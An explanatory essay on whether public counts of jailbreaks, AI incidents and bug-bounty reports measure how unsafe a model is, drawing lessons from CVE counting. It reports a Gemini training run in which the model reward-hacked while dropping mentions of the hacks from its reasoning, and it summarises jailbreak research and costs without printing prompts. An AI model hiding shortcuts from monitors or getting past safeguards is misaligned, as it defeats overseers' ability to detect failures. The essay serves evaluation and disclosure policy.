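# Do counts of reported jailbreaks and failures measure how unsafe an AI model is?

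## What is counted, and three meanings of "unsafe"

A failure count is the number of publicly reported cases in which an AI model did something its developer meant to prevent, or in which its use led to harm. Researchers and companies use such counts to rank models, and governments sometimes act on a single report. In 2026, one alleged failure led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 days after its launch, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026). Whether a higher count points to a less safe model depends on what is counted and what "unsafe" means.

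### Basic terms

Developers use safeguards to keep a chatbot from explaining nerve agents to everyone who asks. They train the model to refuse such requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its use and restrict who gets access. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. Many jailbreaks work on only one request. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyberattacks, though the threshold for "most" varies by source. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that Gleave heads, sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the requests.

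Any number of prompts can exploit the same weakness. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that leaderboard, describes attacks built from 67 components, which combine into more than 100 million variants. A model that fell to all of them would not have 100 million separate flaws. A distinct flaw is therefore one underlying weakness, however many prompts exploit it and however many people report it.

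An incident is an event in which, according to a database or report, an AI system contributed to harm. It need not involve a jailbreak or even a malicious user.

Models also differ in who can access them. A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learned in training. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, but people can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that users can retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing, that nobody can recall the copies, and that the developer cannot make anyone install a fix. The developer of a closed model can monitor how people use it and fix it for everyone at once. But open weights also let many more people study a model and find its flaws, which may make its public record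 look worse.

### Four kinds of number

A headline figure such as "hundreds of jailbreaks" usually counts techniques known to work. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks against four models and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When they tried 500 attacks composed by experts, they found 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. So half as many attempts gave six times the count for Grok and nearly thirteen times the count for Gemini. Success rates followed a similar pattern across models and domains in both searches, and Timm and colleagues conclude that expert guidance made attacks more effective against weaknesses random search had already exposed, rather than revealing new kinds. A count of zero can also mislead, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak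 that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

Incident databases count real-world events, mostly as the press reports them. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database. It recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 the year before, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news automatically and in many languages, logged 435 in January 2026 alone. The difference is mainly due to how the two collect reports. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, assembled 499 incidents from two manually reviewed databases and left out the OECD's, partly because it defines an incident more broadly. They warn that even this set probably misstates how often harms occur, and harms that build up slowly, with no single event to report, are unlikely to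 appear in it.

The entries differ in how many harms they represent. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm by US users. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. For 2025 they found twelve, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Six of the twelve described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composite stories, one based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users.

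Another figure is the number of submissions to bug bounties, programmes that reward outsiders for reporting flaws. This number depends heavily on the programmes' rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that, as of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers to offer any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, the maker of Grok) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. A jailbreak count drawn from those programmes would be zero however weak the model. Counts also depend on acceptance standards. The bounty programme 0DIN says on its *LLM Security Rankings* page that it rejects 83% of submissions.

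An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in a stated test that a human or automated judge scores as successful. Unlike a raw tally, it has a denominator, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is still an estimate that depends on the choice of attacks and judge. The rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers succeed around half the time when they have ten attempts. If we assume for simplicity that the attempts are independent and each works with probability p, then 1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, and p is about 0.067. The same defence could therefore be reported as failing 50% of the time over ten attempts or about 7% of the time per attempt.

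Publishers mix these numbers. On 0DIN's page, a list of the "most jailbroken" model families over six months has Grok first and OpenAI's GPT fifth. The table below it ranks single models by attack success rate, with GPT-5.4 first at 36% (492 of 1,385 probes) and Grok 4.20 second at 34%. Both rankings can be right, because one covers families and the other covers single models, but a reader who remembers only "most jailbroken" will not know which one they saw. Another snapshot of 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings* has two Meta models, Scout and Maverick, at the top of the family list, and it covers 22 models instead of 26. 0DIN also builds its probes from exploits found by its own community of researchers, so a model that attracted more of their attention may face more probes fitted to it. If so, the success rate partly reflects how unevenly the bounty researchers divided their attention among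 models.

### Three meanings of "unsafe"

Even if all these numbers were exact, it would still be unclear what they were meant to measure, because people use "unsafe" for at least three different properties of a model.

One meaning is that the safeguards fail easily, measured per attempt or per hour of work. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker using their toolkit would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For either of the models that withstood the toolkit, finding one would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, that every system tested could be broken, but that over six months the time needed to break some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours. A tally of which models have been jailbroken would rank all of those systems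 equally.

A model can also be unsafe in the sense that its actual use will probably do a lot of harm. Expected harm is the number of uses, times the chance of failure per use, times the average harm of a failure, and the number of uses can easily outweigh the other two factors. Suppose one chatbot fails harmfully in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and has a billion conversations a month, which makes 10,000 failures. Another fails in 1 of every 1,000 but has only a million conversations a month, which makes 1,000 failures. If the failures are equally bad, the first chatbot does ten times as much harm even though its failure rate is a hundred times lower. Expected harm is hard to calculate for real products because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, data on deployment and use are mostly missing or private.

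Harm in use can also occur without anyone defeating the safeguards. In July 2025, after an update relaxed Grok's safety filters, the chatbot produced antisemitic language and praise for Hitler when users prompted it, and screenshots spread across the social network X within hours. Stanford HAI lists the episode as an example of an incident, but it could have happened without adding anything to the list of known jailbreaks for Grok. In most of the incidents that Li and colleagues examined, the harm fell on people who had not interacted with the system.

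The remaining property is the worst harm a determined attacker could do with the model, which depends on what it can do once its safeguards are out of the way. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, ranks much worse on ease of failure than on this property. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests that the UK institute and its American counterpart ran in July 2026. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, which is close to the worst possible result for ease of failure in this domain. Yet in 41 attempts to turn known software flaws into working attacks, it never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so in 20 of 41 attempts on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network,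 Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models.

In this comparison, the testers had switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed US models to measure their full ability. A real attacker would first have to get past those safeguards, which takes effort. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes a more direct way to look for the worst case. OpenAI retrained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still fell short of the company's closed model o3.

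This gap in ability may not last long. On a set of narrow cyber tasks in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. An open-weight model that catches up has the same ability but no lasting safeguards, and its developer cannot withdraw it after release.

Technique tallies, bounty submissions and attack success rates mainly indicate how easily a model fails. Incident databases come closer to measuring harm in use, but they don't record how many times the model was used. None of the four measures the worst harm possible with the model, which requires testing what it can do.

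### From flaws to reports

Now set severity aside and ask only whether a count of reported flaws reflects the number of flaws a model has. A flaw enters the public count only if somebody finds it and the finding then becomes public. This gives a simple identity:

expected reports = distinct flaws × discovery probability × reporting probability

The discovery probability is the chance that someone finds a given flaw, given the search effort people have spent in hours, queries or money. The reporting probability is the chance that a found flaw enters the count. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, but the identity still holds if the discovery probability is the average over all flaws and the reporting probability is the expected share of found flaws that get reported. The identity also assumes that whoever keeps the count has merged duplicate reports of the same flaw.

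The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Distinct flaws | Share found | Share of those reported | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Model B | 20 | 90% | 80% | 14.4 |

Model A has five times as many flaws as Model B but about a third as many reports, so ranking the two by their counts would get them the wrong way round. The reversal comes from visibility, the product of the two probabilities, which is 5% for A's flaws and 72% for B's. A flaw in B is therefore 14.4 times as likely to become public, which more than offsets A's fivefold excess of flaws. If each flaw becomes public independently of the others, the counts will typically differ from their expected values by only about two reports, so B would look worse almost every time.

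Someone who knew both probabilities could undo the distortion by dividing each model's reports by its visibility, so 5 reports at 5% visibility means 100 flaws, and 14.4 at 72% means 20. Without the probabilities, the counts are weak evidence of how many flaws each model has. If we knew only that each model's visibility was between 5% and 72%, A's 5 reports could mean anywhere from 7 to 100 flaws, and B's 14.4 anywhere from 20 to 288.

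Incident counts also depend on exposure, the opportunity for failure to occur, which can be measured in users, conversations, or, for a self-driving car, miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues separate incident counts into the tendency to observe and report, the scale of use, and the frequency of harm per unit of use. A rise in any of these raises the count, but only a rise in harm per unit of use means that the systems have become more dangerous to use.

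A count of reported flaws therefore tracks the number of actual flaws only if flaws are equally likely to be found and reported in each model being compared, or if someone can correct for the differences. There is reason to doubt that the likelihoods are equal for AI models. In the tests by Timm and colleagues, changing only the search method multiplied the counts, and developers' reporting rules range from paid bounties to outright exclusion. The remaining question is whether anyone can measure these differences well enough to correct for them.

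## How a failure becomes a public report

To correct for unequal finding and reporting, we need to know where failures drop out of the record. Mengesha and colleagues describe six successive filters between a harm and a public database. The harm has to be detectable (detection), and somebody has to recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). Somebody has to make a record that survives (recording), and the record has to reach a person who reports it (disclosure). Then a database has to pick up the report (capture), and the event has to meet the database's definition of an incident (scope). In the identity above, detection and attribution make up the discovery probability, and the other four make up the reporting probability.

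In a hypothetical case, a man in Porto asks a chatbot how much of his heart medicine to take. It tells him to take twice the right dose. He follows the advice and spends two nights in hospital.

### Detection and attribution

The man's collapse makes the harm easy to notice. If he had only felt dizzy for a week, the failure would probably have gone unnoticed. Slow or widely spread harms are especially likely to be missed. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country. No applicant has the means to pursue a claim, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

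Failures can also become harder to detect without becoming rarer. Developers often look for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way of scoring well on a task without doing it, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. A model can avoid such a penalty by leaving a shortcut out of its reasoning, as well as by not taking it.

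The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and features of its solutions that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Someone reading the reasoning could have spotted about 89 of the 100 and about 80 of the 126. The visible count would therefore have fallen by about a tenth while the real count rose by about a quarter. Anyone who tracked only the hacking-related terms would have inferred a much larger improvement.

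In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning it in the first run. That first run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so its figures don't show how often released Gemini models take shortcuts. Dragan and Popa cite this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer that did might find and report fewer failures even if its model had more of them.

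A harm is reported as an AI failure only if someone connects it to AI. The hospital in Porto will record an accidental overdose unless the man mentions the chatbot. To count a failure against a particular model, someone must also know which model was involved. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed all 962 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. In 9.4% of them, the database named neither the developer of the system nor the organisation or person using it, so these incidents add to the total for AI but not to any developer's count. Four-fifths of them involved deepfakes.

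### Recording

The man may have deleted the conversation by the time anyone asks about it. Companies can also have reasons not to create a record. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits could deter developers from documenting risks, because "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence." Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who cite this warning, think the same fear gives companies a reason to leave jailbreak reports unacknowledged. Either response would lower a developer's count.

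Their evidence that this happens is indirect. In April 2026, OpenAI testified in support of a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, then backed away from the bill after public criticism. That shows the company cared about liability, but not that this concern led it to ignore any report.

A jailbreak usually passes these first three filters easily because the researcher was looking for it, knows which model failed, and has the transcript. Whether it becomes public depends mostly on disclosure.

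### Disclosure

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To take part, researchers need the company's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, they may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

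Some secrecy is justified because, until the developer fixes a powerful jailbreak, anyone who learns of it can use it to extract dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that posting such a jailbreak openly is unsafe, but they object that the agreements have no end date. Under the older practice in software security, researchers kept quiet for a few months while the company fixed the flaw, and then they could publish. In the meantime, they could also warn other affected companies, which the AI bounty terms do not clearly allow. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models could therefore remain unfixed at all but one of them and be missing from every public count.

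These agreements lower the public counts for OpenAI and Anthropic, and they hide some of the most serious jailbreaks, because the bounties pay for those. They may also discourage researchers from taking part. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, many users of the forum Hacker News criticised the terms. One wrote that the work was "very much within my areas of interest" but that the agreement was "a lot to ask". Forum comments cannot show how many capable people stayed away.

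Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently. After the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5, the company opened an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. This should raise the public count for Fable 5. A comparison of published cyber jailbreaks would make Fable 5 look worse than a model whose developer has no such programme. A comparison across domains might also make Fable 5 look weaker in cybersecurity than in biology, only because researchers are allowed to discuss cyber jailbreaks but not biology ones.

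Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, so their official count stays at zero. Google argues that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", which makes a programme designed for ordinary software bugs unsuitable. It relies instead on reporting features inside its products. This argument has some merit, because blocking the reported prompt may not remove the underlying weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples.

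They also tried Google's reporting features, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting unlawful content. Neither let them describe how a jailbreak worked, and neither came with a promise of action. The limits of these features are a stronger objection than the dispute over how quickly weaknesses can be fixed, because a company that needs years to fix a weakness could still accept reports of it and publish how many it received.

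SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent it a universal jailbreak for the company's model, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. This is one report to one company, but it illustrates how ignoring a report can push counts in opposite directions. The report adds nothing to any official figure, and the researcher may then post the jailbreak on X, where it adds to the model's reputation for being easy to break.

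Some people publish failures to get attention, retaliate against a company or force a quick fix. These motives raise counts, and the wish for attention probably raises them most for famous models, since breaking an obscure one impresses fewer people. Other incentives lower counts. Probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and the legal protections that companies offer security researchers may not cover jailbreaks, so some finders will keep quiet. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market. These incentives differ for open-weight models, because their developers cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded.

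When a report reaches a developer, the developer decides how severe the jailbreak is, often by criteria it does not publish. The same finding can rank as top severity at one company and barely matter at another. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to grade low and pushes down any count of "severe" or "universal" jailbreaks. Letting researchers decide instead would not solve the problem, because those whose payment or reputation depends on severity have a reason to grade high.

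Most of this evidence comes from two people who have reported jailbreaks themselves and want the rules changed, though anyone can check the programme terms they quote. Nobody has measured how much each incentive changes a count, so the evidence is stronger on whether an incentive raises or lowers the count than on the size of the effect.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports all year, grade them against one standard, and notify every affected developer under a limited embargo. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. The clearinghouse would follow the example of the CERT Coordination Center, which since 1988 has worked with researchers and companies to get software flaws fixed. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI,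 an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the centre's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can choose not to engage with it. A clearinghouse that all developers used would make disclosure and grading more equal, but it would still receive more reports about the models that more people tried to break.

### Reports required by law

Legal duties could make disclosure depend less on incentives. The main ones cover only some developers and some harms, as Mengesha and colleagues explain.

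| Law | Who must report what | State of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities | Originally due to apply from August 2026; the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office | Applies since August 2025 |
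| California SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers must report catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same developers and events as in California | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these laws requires the reports to be public. In the EU, they go to different authorities, and no one has a mandate to combine or publish them. Mengesha and colleagues add that the EU's definition of a "serious incident" leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports.

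A developer could therefore obey all of these laws without adding to its public count. If the Porto chatbot runs on a model that the EU classes as posing systemic risk, the model's provider might have to report the overdose to the AI Office, but journalists and researchers would not see the report. A jailbreak that a researcher finds before it harms anyone would usually trigger none of these duties.

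### Capture by a database

Companies seldom publicly report their own incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 incidents from three public databases with filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, in which listed companies must warn investors of important risks. For 1,901 of the incidents, the company involved had filings from both before and after the incident. In half of these cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next filing. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%).

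The filings named the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or the concentration of power. Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, Meta before 41%, and Amazon before only 8 of 150. These figures are a generous measure of openness, because a general warning about a type of risk counts even if the company never acknowledges the incident. But the law requires companies to disclose only what matters to investors, so a missing warning does not mean that a company broke the law. The comparison leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

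Companies have also begun to name more types of AI risk in their filings. As they did, the share of incidents involving a type of risk that never appeared in the company's filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

Because companies report so little, incident databases depend on press coverage and the people who submit it. Richards and colleagues found that almost all the reports in the AI Incident Database come from English-language media. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined the 657 incidents the database held in May 2024. Seven submitters, counting "Anonymous" as one, accounted for just over 70% of them. "Anonymous" may stand for many people, but four named individuals had submitted nearly half of the incidents. The most common source was *The Guardian*, followed by *The Verge* and *The New York Times*.

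Richards and colleagues point out that the most active submitters are or were editors of the database, so their interests can affect what it contains. Seven incidents involve police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Many of the reports on police uses of AI came from a small team of editors, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the cluster. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor measure of public interest. One prolific submitter told the researchers that they stopped looking for more articles when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

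According to Mengesha and colleagues, the database had received 5,866 submissions by 2026, and 123 named contributors sent 4,932 of them. Some of these contributors use keyword alerts and translation tools, so they might find a story about the overdose in a Portuguese local newspaper, but they would be much more likely to find a similar story from Boston. This raises the counts for American consumer products and lowers those for models that people mainly use in other languages. No one knows how many incidents the database misses for this reason.

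The OECD's automated monitor does not rely on volunteers, but it can count one event several times. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit or long feature that appears weeks after an event may become a new entry. When Mengesha and colleagues ran their search for chatbot self-harm cases there too, they found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

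### Scope

Whether an event counts as an incident depends on the database's definition. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event", and its editors ask only for a plausible argument that harm occurred. The OECD classifies events that could plausibly have led to harm as hazards and counts them separately. If a chatbot recommends a double dose but the patient checks the leaflet in time, the event could therefore be an incident in the AI Incident Database and a hazard in the OECD's.

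The definition used by the AIAAIC repository, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies, requires a "sudden" event. Li and colleagues point out that a model trained on copyrighted art may produce a copyright violation today and also devalue artists' work over many years. A database can record the violation but probably won't record the gradual loss of value. A broad scope, however, can add entries that a stricter database would reject. Agarwal and Nene found an AIAAIC entry about scientific journals that had published papers with AI-generated introductions. In their view, it did not meet the OECD's definition of an incident.

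Jailbreaks fit these definitions badly, because a researcher's successful test may harm nobody. The AI Incident Database still includes some tests, such as those among its self-harm entries for 2025. A model's incident count can therefore rise because researchers tested it, even if no member of the public was harmed.

### How the losses multiply

Mengesha and colleagues argue that biases at the different filters multiply, but they give no pass rates. As a made-up example, if each of the six filters lets through 80% of the failures that reach it, about 26% (0.8⁶) get through all six.

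Small differences between models compound in the same way. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 harmful failures. Chatbot A is a famous American product, and 90% of its failures pass each filter. Chatbot B is less well known and its users mostly write in languages other than English, so only 70% of its failures pass each filter.

| Filter | A's failures remaining | B's failures remaining |
|---|---|---|
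| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Detection | 900 | 700 |
| Attribution | 810 | 490 |
| Recording | 729 | 343 |
| Disclosure | 656 | 240 |
| Capture | 590 | 168 |
| Scope | 531 | 118 |

A ends up with 4.5 times as many reported failures as B, although both cause the same number of failures and A's pass rate at each filter is less than a third higher than B's.

Each filter's pass rate has to be calculated from only the failures that reached that filter. Multiplying rates averaged over all failures could exaggerate the losses, because failures that easily pass one filter often easily pass others. A fatal car crash, for example, is easy to notice and also likely to attract investigators and reporters. For the same reason, the failures that reach a database are more dramatic than those that don't.

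Each chatbot's count rises and falls in step with its real failures as long as the pass rates stay the same. This is one reason Mengesha and colleagues trust trends, once adjusted for use, more than totals. But pass rates do change. If B's developer made it easier to disclose failures, so that 90% of the recorded ones were reported instead of 70%, B's count would rise from 118 to about 151, and anyone who used the count to measure safety would conclude that the chatbot had become more dangerous.

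## What decades of software vulnerability counts show

Software security has a public catalogue of flaws going back to 1999, and in a few cases the records are good enough to show which factor behind a count changed. In 2024, for example, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, took over the public reporting of their own security flaws, and the count soon rose more than tenfold.

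### How a flaw gets a number

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could exploit. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and people also call a single entry "a CVE". Each entry has an identifier made of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2025-68750. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the catalogue but leaves most of the numbering to approved organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities. Microsoft, for example, numbers the flaws in its own products. The authority decides whether a reported problem is a vulnerability and whether it needs one number or several. The US National Vulnerability Database then adds details, including a severity score from 0 to 10.

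The catalogue is free and covers most widely used software, so it offers an easy way to rank products by security. Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026) ranks vendors by CVE count for the first half of 2026. Linux had the most with 2,308, followed by Google with 1,752. The third entry was "n/a" with 1,308, presumably for CVEs that named no vendor. Microsoft had 843 and Apple 284.

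Greg Kroah-Hartman, the kernel maintainer who posted these figures, also posted a ranking by product because Google and Microsoft each make many products. Linux still led, but Microsoft's highest entry was a single version of Windows 10, with 284. He argues that Linux leads because it reports more fully, whereas Apple and Microsoft request CVEs only for flaws they class as "high". He has an interest in that explanation, but the history of the kernel's count supports his claim about Linux.

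### Christey and Martin's four biases

*Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) names four biases that make rankings based on vulnerability counts unreliable. Christey helped maintain a vulnerability database at MITRE, and Martin helped maintain the Open Sourced Vulnerability Database (OSVDB).

Selection bias comes from what researchers choose to examine. In August 2008, one researcher used a crude but effective method to find symlink flaws, in which an attacker plants a link that makes a program open or overwrite the wrong file. The resulting spike in that category stood out against ten years of records. Starting in 2012, two researchers concentrated on a single product, and its count also rose sharply. Comparing that count with a rival product's would mostly have measured where the two researchers spent their time.

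Publication bias arises because finders choose which flaws to make public. A prominent researcher had published many flaws in the systems that control power plants and factories. He then started a business and kept his new findings private to gain an edge over competitors. Those findings were left out of the count, although the flaws were still there. Tripwire, a security company, criticized an attempt to judge Android's security from CVE counts, arguing that researchers often leave findings unpublished and vendors avoid disclosure when they can.

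Abstraction bias, a term that Christey and Martin coined, comes from how a database splits or merges flaws. One database may give ten flaws a single identifier while another gives each flaw its own. OSVDB (2006) explained that the security company Secunia would create several records for a flaw in a component that several companies ship, while CVE usually would not.

Measurement bias comes from errors in checking and scoring flaws. When a report is vague, analysts often assume the worst possible impact, so poorly written reports can raise a product's severity scores. Scores can also be missing. The US National Vulnerability Database now analyses its lowest-priority entries only on request, and in 2026 it set aside about 29,000 older entries in this way, according to *432 Linux kernel CVEs in two days*, a guide by the consultancy noze. Anyone who counts only "severe" CVEs now has to decide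 how to treat entries that have no score.

Selection bias changes the probability that a flaw is discovered, and publication bias changes the probability that it is reported. Abstraction bias means that one report may not correspond to one distinct flaw. Measurement bias causes false reports to be counted and distorts any count that depends on severity.

### The Linux kernel changes its rules

For decades, the Linux kernel's developers cared little about CVEs and sometimes removed the identifiers from their descriptions of fixes. Outsiders requested most of the numbers, often for questionable flaws. The developers became a numbering authority in February 2024 to regain control. The best available figures, from Leemhuis's report *Linux* for the German technology site Heise, show that the kernel had four to six new CVEs a week for years before the change and about 55 a week after it.

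*How kernel CVE numbers are assigned* (Jones, 2024), by a member of the kernel's CVE team, describes the new rules. Three developers read every fix going into the stable versions of the kernel and vote on whether it might matter for security. A fix with three votes gets a number, and one with two votes gets a second review. The team does not try to judge severity, because the kernel runs on everything from phones to hospital equipment, and a flaw that nobody can reach on one device may be easy to exploit on another. In the first months, the team gave CVE numbers to 863 of 16,514 changes, or about 5%.

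The team's yearly totals need careful reading because the year in a kernel identifier is the year developers fixed the flaw, and the team has also been working backwards through old fixes. The first column of figures below comes from *CVEs issued by the Linux kernel CNA* (Greg KH, 2024). The last column comes from a post by Kroah-Hartman, under the name gregkh, after the team had processed its 10,000th identifier. All the figures exclude identifiers the team later rejected.

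| Year of the fix | CVEs as of May 2024 | As of April 2025 | At the 10,000th identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 13 | 14 | 17 |
| 2021 | 304 | 728 | 732 |
| 2022 | 43 | 1,098 | 2,041 |
| 2023 | 180 | 493 | 1,464 |
| 2024 | 435 | 3,067 | 3,069 |
| 2025 | – | 384 | 2,421 |
| Total | 977 | 5,786 | 9,746 |

Sorting by publication date gives a different total for the same year. The team published 4,451 CVEs in 2024 and another 1,502 by mid-April 2025, for a total of 5,953. The table's total as of April 2025 is 5,786, or 5,950 with the 164 rejected identifiers, so the two tallies agree to within three and differ only in how they assign entries to years. At that point, no more than 3,151 identifiers, including rejected ones, were for fixes made in 2024, so at least 1,300 of the 4,451 CVEs published that year were for older fixes.

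The row for 2022 is the clearest evidence that the count is a poor measure of how safe the kernel is. The count for that year grew from 43 to 2,041, even though the developers had made all of those fixes in 2022. Someone comparing the kernel's security in 2022 with another system's would have reached very different conclusions depending on when they downloaded the data.

A kernel flaw gets its CVE number after it is fixed, so a kernel CVE also describes a flaw that the latest version no longer has. The new rules may even have made users safer, because many companies had installed only the fixes that carried a CVE. Jones writes that these companies missed hundreds of other fixes that mattered for security.

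If developers fixed flaws at about the same rate before and after the change, the old system assigned CVE numbers to roughly a tenth as many fixes as the new one does. That doesn't mean it missed nine-tenths of the real vulnerabilities. Leemhuis reports that many outsiders, and some kernel developers, think a lot of the new entries describe no real vulnerability. The team had rejected only 254 of its first 10,000 identifiers, but it also decides which objections to accept. Whether or not the new entries describe real vulnerabilities, the change in rules raised the kernel's rank among CVE issuers. LWN's *Kroah-Hartman* quotes him as saying that the kernel went from issuing no CVEs to being the third-largest issuer in 2024 and the largest in 2025.

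### Better searching in 2026

The kernel's count jumped again in 2026, this time because people searched better. According to TechSpot (2026), releases 6.9 to 6.19 averaged around 500 CVEs each, while version 7.0 had about 1,000 and 7.2 had more than 1,500. AI tools found most of the flaws in the recent releases. Most were minor or affected outdated drivers and features, so many had probably been in the code for years. Maintainers responded by deleting some old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN, an obsolete kind of telephone line, which removed dozens of flaws.

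Microsoft had a similar year. On 13 October it released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws, compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, reports that Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Attackers were already exploiting only one of the flaws. Reports of the release's size differ. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, counts 1,413 flaws, while gHale (2026), in *Patch Tuesday Fixes 1,415 Vulnerabilities*, counts 1,415. gHale reports that 85 were rated "critical", and Krebs reports at least 78.

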